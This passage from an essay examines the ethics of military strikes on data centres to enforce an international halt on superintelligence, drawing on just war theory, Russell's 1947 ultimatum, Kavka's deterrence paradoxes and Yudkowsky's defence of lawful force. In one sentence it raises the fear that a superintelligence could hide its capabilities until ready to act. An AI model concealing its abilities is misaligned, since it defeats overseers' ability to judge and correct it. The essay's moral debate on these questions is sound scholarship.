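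A strike can destroy a building without stopping the project, as the case of Iran suggests. A low chance of success doesn't rule out force when every alternative is worse, but it does reduce the number of deaths the strike can justify. To justify a raid that would delay a determined great power by six months, a state would therefore need a very good account of what that time would be used for.

**Proportionality** requires the allies to weigh the harm they expect to do against the harm they expect to prevent, giving extra weight to deaths they cause. This is roughly the calculation with the factor of 28. Just war theory has not settled how far into the future they should look. If they count people who may live in a thousand years, almost any strike with a real chance of preventing extinction becomes proportionate, provided the war itself wouldn't ruin the future. A government should not rely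 on that argument, because the people it would endanger could hardly check it.

Other rules apply to how the allies carry out the attack. The allies may not target civilians, and the civilian deaths they foresee must be proportionate to the military gain. Most people in a data center are civilians, and its computers may also serve hospitals or banks. The allies could reduce civilian deaths by giving a warning and striking at night. Under the draft agreement, members are to limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives them wide discretion. The agreement is stricter about motive, since members may not use a strike to take territory or change a government. They must also publicly explain what they are attacking and what would make them stop.

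The allies' council would review each strike afterward. If it decides by consensus, as it does on inspections, the country that carried out the strike could block any finding against itself.

### Attacking before the danger is imminent

A state attacks preemptively when its enemy is about to attack, and preventively when the enemy does not yet have any realistic plan to attack. Governments and philosophers are much more willing to defend preemptive attacks. The encyclopedia's entry on war accepts that a preventive war could in principle be a last resort. But it concludes that international law should keep its restrictions, because leaders tend to overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its side effects. It uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq as its example of what happens when leaders stretch the idea of last resort.

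An enforcement strike is preventive by this definition, since the target isn't planning to attack anyone. The draft agreement allows action when a state is building superintelligence or "imminently intends" to start. The forbidden work must therefore be under way or imminent, but the disaster could be years away or never come.

Supporters can reply that imminence is only a rough guide. It matters partly because it shows that the danger is real and partly because it shows that waiting is too risky. If a superintelligence hides what it can do until it is ready to act, as Yudkowsky fears, the last chance to stop it may pass before anyone sees the danger. This is a reasonable argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. The allies would be asking the world to accept a strike without the evidence that normally distinguishes defense from aggression. Other governments could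 use the same argument to justify bombing a rival's biology laboratory, or its AI companies, over a danger that only they could see.

Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped most later writing on the ethics of war, allows an exception even to the ban on attacking civilians. In a "supreme emergency," a state may kill them deliberately if it has no other way to avert an imminent and monstrous danger. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities while it was fighting the Nazis almost alone. He thinks the excuse had expired long before British and American bombers destroyed Dresden near the end of the war.

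Human extinction is certainly terrible enough to qualify for the supreme emergency exception, but the threat must also be imminent. Critics of the exception doubt that anyone should be allowed to use it. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks why only states should benefit from it, when a persecuted people without a state may face a worse threat. He also worries that leaders will see supreme emergencies everywhere. Absolutists reply that deliberately killing innocent people is wrong whatever the alternative.

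The allies don't need Walzer's exception to bomb a building, but they might be tempted to use it later, because destroying the computers would leave the engineers alive and able to start again. Someone who thinks preventing extinction excuses everything will have trouble explaining why the allies shouldn't bomb the engineers' homes too.

### Russell's ultimatum

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the Soviet Union to get them soon and feared that an arms race would end in general destruction. He wanted a world government, or at least international control of atomic energy, and was ready to threaten the Soviets with war to get it. In December 1947 he imagined a powerful alliance telling them, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He was inclined to think the Soviets would give in.

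People have long argued about whether Bertrand Russell advocated preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues write that he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and cite him as a sign of what leaders might consider in a race for superintelligence. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, more carefully distinguishes a call for war from an ultimatum backed by the threat of war, and asks whether the person proposing the ultimatum expects the other side to accept it. Perkins finds that until 1948 Russell publicly called for an ultimatum that he expected the Soviets to accept. In May 1948, Russell wrote to Walter Marseille that he did not think they would yield without war, but he still recommended the policy. Perkins calls that position morally offensive.

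Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, agrees that Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent it. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, still thinks Russell called for preventive war. Lackey had argued earlier that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty is hardly different from an unconditional call for war. He has a point, because a state that threatens war over a demand the other side is bound to refuse has in effect chosen war.

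Yudkowsky has had much the same argument with his critics. He too wants a threat that works without anyone carrying it out, and complains that people leave out the condition. By Perkins's test, Yudkowsky's North Korean example is more defensible than his Russian one, because he doubts that North Korea would retaliate. In the Russian example, the allies strike even though they are certain of nuclear retaliation, which is closer to the letter to Marseille.

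Russell had also set out conditions for such a war in 1945. The holdout had to be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war had to be winnable without completely exhausting the winners, and the world government had to be democratic and intended to make war less likely. A halt led by the United States and China would not be democratic, though it would govern little besides AI. A strike on North Korea might meet the condition about exhaustion, but a war with Russia or China would not.

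He gave up the idea after the Soviets tested an atomic bomb in 1949, because a quick victory was no longer plausible. After both sides had hydrogen bombs, he became a leader of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. For some years he denied having supported preventive war, and in 1953 he called the story a Communist invention. The Spectator (1996) reports that when a BBC interviewer asked him about it in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He also said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." Perkins suspects that the confusion in his later accounts came partly from embarrassment about the letter.

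Russell's reversal shows how much his policy depended on fighting someone who couldn't hit back. An alliance facing a nuclear power starts from the position in which he gave that policy up. The reversal doesn't show that he had been wrong to threaten war in 1947, because the facts had changed by then.

He also misjudged the alternatives. In a November 1948 talk, he said that if Soviet policy didn't change, the West could fight before the Soviets had the bomb, fight after they had it, or submit. He left out decades of armed peace, which is what happened, even though he had suggested something like it in 1945. Perhaps the world was lucky, but a very intelligent man had still reasoned his way toward a terrible war by leaving out an option. Anyone who says the only choices are airstrikes and extinction should look for options they have left out.

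Albert Einstein shared Russell's aims and his fear of an arms race, but he did not want to threaten anyone. He would have invited the Soviets to join a world government and, if they refused, started one that they could join later. According to Blitz, both men allowed war in exceptional circumstances, against an enemy opposed to "life as such," though Einstein applied the exception more strictly. An uncontrolled superintelligence might count as such an enemy, but a government building one by mistake would not, and the allies would be bombing that government.

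### Tyranny or annihilation

Once both sides had large arsenals, the argument turned to whether the West should risk the end of humanity to avoid Soviet rule. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, in a 1958 book on the atomic bomb, compared losing life with losing a life worth living. He thought totalitarian rule over the whole world could be bad enough to justify the risk of nuclear war, but that nobody could settle the choice by calculation. Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and a fierce anti-communist, debated Russell in print the same year. Hook thought that people who will accept anything to stay alive end up betraying everything else, and that the West could best avoid both war and surrender by showing it was ready to fight.

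By then Russell thought that submission was better than nuclear war if those were the only choices, because people can outlive a tyranny but can't recover from extinction. He hoped that a movement for disarmament would provide a third choice.

In the AI case, the war is the lesser disaster. Jaspers and Hook had to defend risking everyone's death to avoid something people would survive, whereas Yudkowsky wants to risk a nuclear war that humanity would probably survive to avoid everyone's death. Russell's reason for preferring submission therefore supports Yudkowsky's ranking of the two disasters, and anyone who accepted Hook's gamble can't consistently call Yudkowsky's unthinkable. They can still say the danger from AI is less certain, because nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in Budapest in 1956.

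The American philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a similar choice about whether the West should keep its nuclear weapons. He thought Soviet domination was more likely if the West gave them up than nuclear war was if it kept them, though nuclear war would be the worse disaster. Nobody could reliably estimate either probability. He argued that in such a situation, if both disasters are extremely bad, it can be rational to choose the course that makes disaster of any kind less likely, and he used this argument to defend keeping the weapons.

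Kavka's rule treats the two disasters alike, so applying it to the halt amounts to assuming that a nuclear war would kill everyone. If p is 10 percent and r is 30 percent, the break-even risk is 3.2 percent, as calculated earlier. On the middle estimate for a full exchange, the halt lowers the chance of either disaster from 10 percent to about 7.3 percent. In the Cold War, the rule applied to a choice between making disaster less likely and making it less severe. If the middle estimates are right, the halt does both. But if p is 1 percent and r is 10 percent, the break-even risk drops to about 0.1 percent, and enforcement makes a disaster more likely.

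### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Kavka is better known for a puzzle about threats: threatening nuclear retaliation may prevent a war, even though carrying out the threat would be monstrous. If one country destroys another with nuclear weapons, the victim's submarines can still retaliate, but this would save nobody. Kavka describes a nation that knows its retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, including people in countries that had no part in the attack. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* he adds that it might fill the air with enough dust and ash to end the human race.

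*Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989) states a common principle that if an act would be wrong in certain circumstances, it is also wrong to intend to do it if they arise. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin names the philosopher Anthony Kenny among those who condemn nuclear deterrence because using the weapons would be wrong. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) rejects the principle for extreme cases. He thinks so much is at stake that it could be right to form the intention, though wrong to act on it. He also recognizes that rational, good people can't simply decide to intend something so terrible, and that they might have to make themselves worse for the threat to be sincere.

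McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also doubts that deterrence is wrong because of the intention behind it, though he thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence on other grounds. David Lewis, replying to Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, grants the paradox but adds that forming a deterrent intention might be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to work.

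An enforcement strike is easier to defend than nuclear retaliation because it still does some good after deterrence has failed, by destroying the computers. Someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks the data center will probably kill everyone, faces no paradox, since he would think it right to carry out the threat. The paradox returns for someone who puts that probability at 10 percent, because they may support threatening to strike a great power but oppose actually doing it.

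Democratic governments would find it hard to hide whether they meant to carry out a threatened strike, because voters and newspapers would debate it for years in advance and a rival could follow the debate. Lewis's ordinary reasons against making an empty threat then matter more than the paradox of deterrence. If the allies wouldn't strike, the threat may fail to deter anyone, and having made it could push them into a war they had decided against.

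### The charge of naive utilitarianism

When the TIME article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, one commenter wrote that it was time to take warnings about naive utilitarianism seriously. Naive utilitarianism means doing something that sounds crazy because it comes out best in a quick calculation of expected value. Effective altruists had particular reason to worry about this because Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, had been arrested for fraud a few months earlier, after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed.

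The warning makes sense even to someone who judges actions only by their results, because a quick calculation leaves out the errors of the person making it, the trust that breaking a rule destroys, and the other people who will break it next. Another commenter noted that someone who is 99 percent sure of doom, when most experts are not, should hesitate before doing anything drastic. The commenter added that recommending a policy is less dangerous than acting alone, because governments will also hear from other experts. This distinction is fair to Yudkowsky, who asked governments to announce a rule and did not tell anyone to bomb something. The charge is more convincing against his deleted reply about how many people may die, and against anyone who would use the earlier formulas as a reason to order a strike.

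His defenders on the forum compared the plan to NATO. Under Article 5 of its treaty, members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. A Russian occupation of Estonia, which has about 1.4 million people, would surely be less bad than a global nuclear war. Yet the alliance promises to run some risk of that war to prevent the occupation, because a credible promise makes an invasion less likely. Western countries also accepted some nuclear risk when they armed Ukraine. Few people call either policy insane, even though nobody consulted people elsewhere who also bear the risk, such as Nigerian farmers.

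The comparison with NATO shows that willingness to run some nuclear risk is normal. But NATO's promise covers armed attacks, which are easy to recognize, and any government can avoid triggering it by staying out of its neighbors' territory. Governments have also had more than seventy years to get used to it. The halt would prohibit something that countries now do openly and regard as their own business. Common practice is also weak evidence that imposing such a risk is right, since McMahan and others think nuclear deterrence was wrong all along.

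### Force that works like law

Yudkowsky's own defense rests on the difference between law and violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* to explain why calling for airstrikes by states doesn't imply approving of such attacks. All law depends on force, he says, including tax law, but people know they can pay their taxes and be left alone. He argues that lawful force comes from a short list of sources, under rules people can learn, and is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided."

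His second reason against private violence is that it wouldn't work, because stopping one executive or company would leave the others to carry on. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does nothing for the child however desperate the parent is. Relying on this argument is odd, because it leaves open what he would say if killing puppies did cure cancer. But he says he chose it to reach readers whom a moral argument would not convince.

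The point about predictability is strong when applied to governments. Yudkowsky cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings as a sign that it would back down, and Yudkowsky thinks a similar misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait. A state that knows exactly which computers would be bombed can decide not to build them. That makes the halt much better than frightened governments bombing each other's projects without warning.

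It does less for people who have no say in whether their government complies. North Korea's leaders could avoid a strike by closing the data center, but a technician who works there may have no say in that decision, and the Nigerian farmer can't avoid a nuclear winter by complying. Yudkowsky admits that predictable laws can also be unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of the harvest. A country that refused to join the halt could see itself in the same position, under a rule that others made and will enforce by bombing.

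Commenters on the TIME article asked how many countries have to agree before the threat counts as law. If NATO alone adopts the halt, it is hard to see what authority it has to bomb China. If China joins, it isn't obvious that Russia has to obey. Countries have established procedures for passing their own laws, but only the UN Security Council has a procedure that lets some states legislate for the rest, and Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each have a veto there.

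The rule would look most like law if it also bound the countries that enforce it, as the draft agreement does on paper. Under its terms, if an American company secretly broke the limits and the US government failed to stop it, China could bomb a data center in Texas, and the United States would have agreed in advance not to retaliate.
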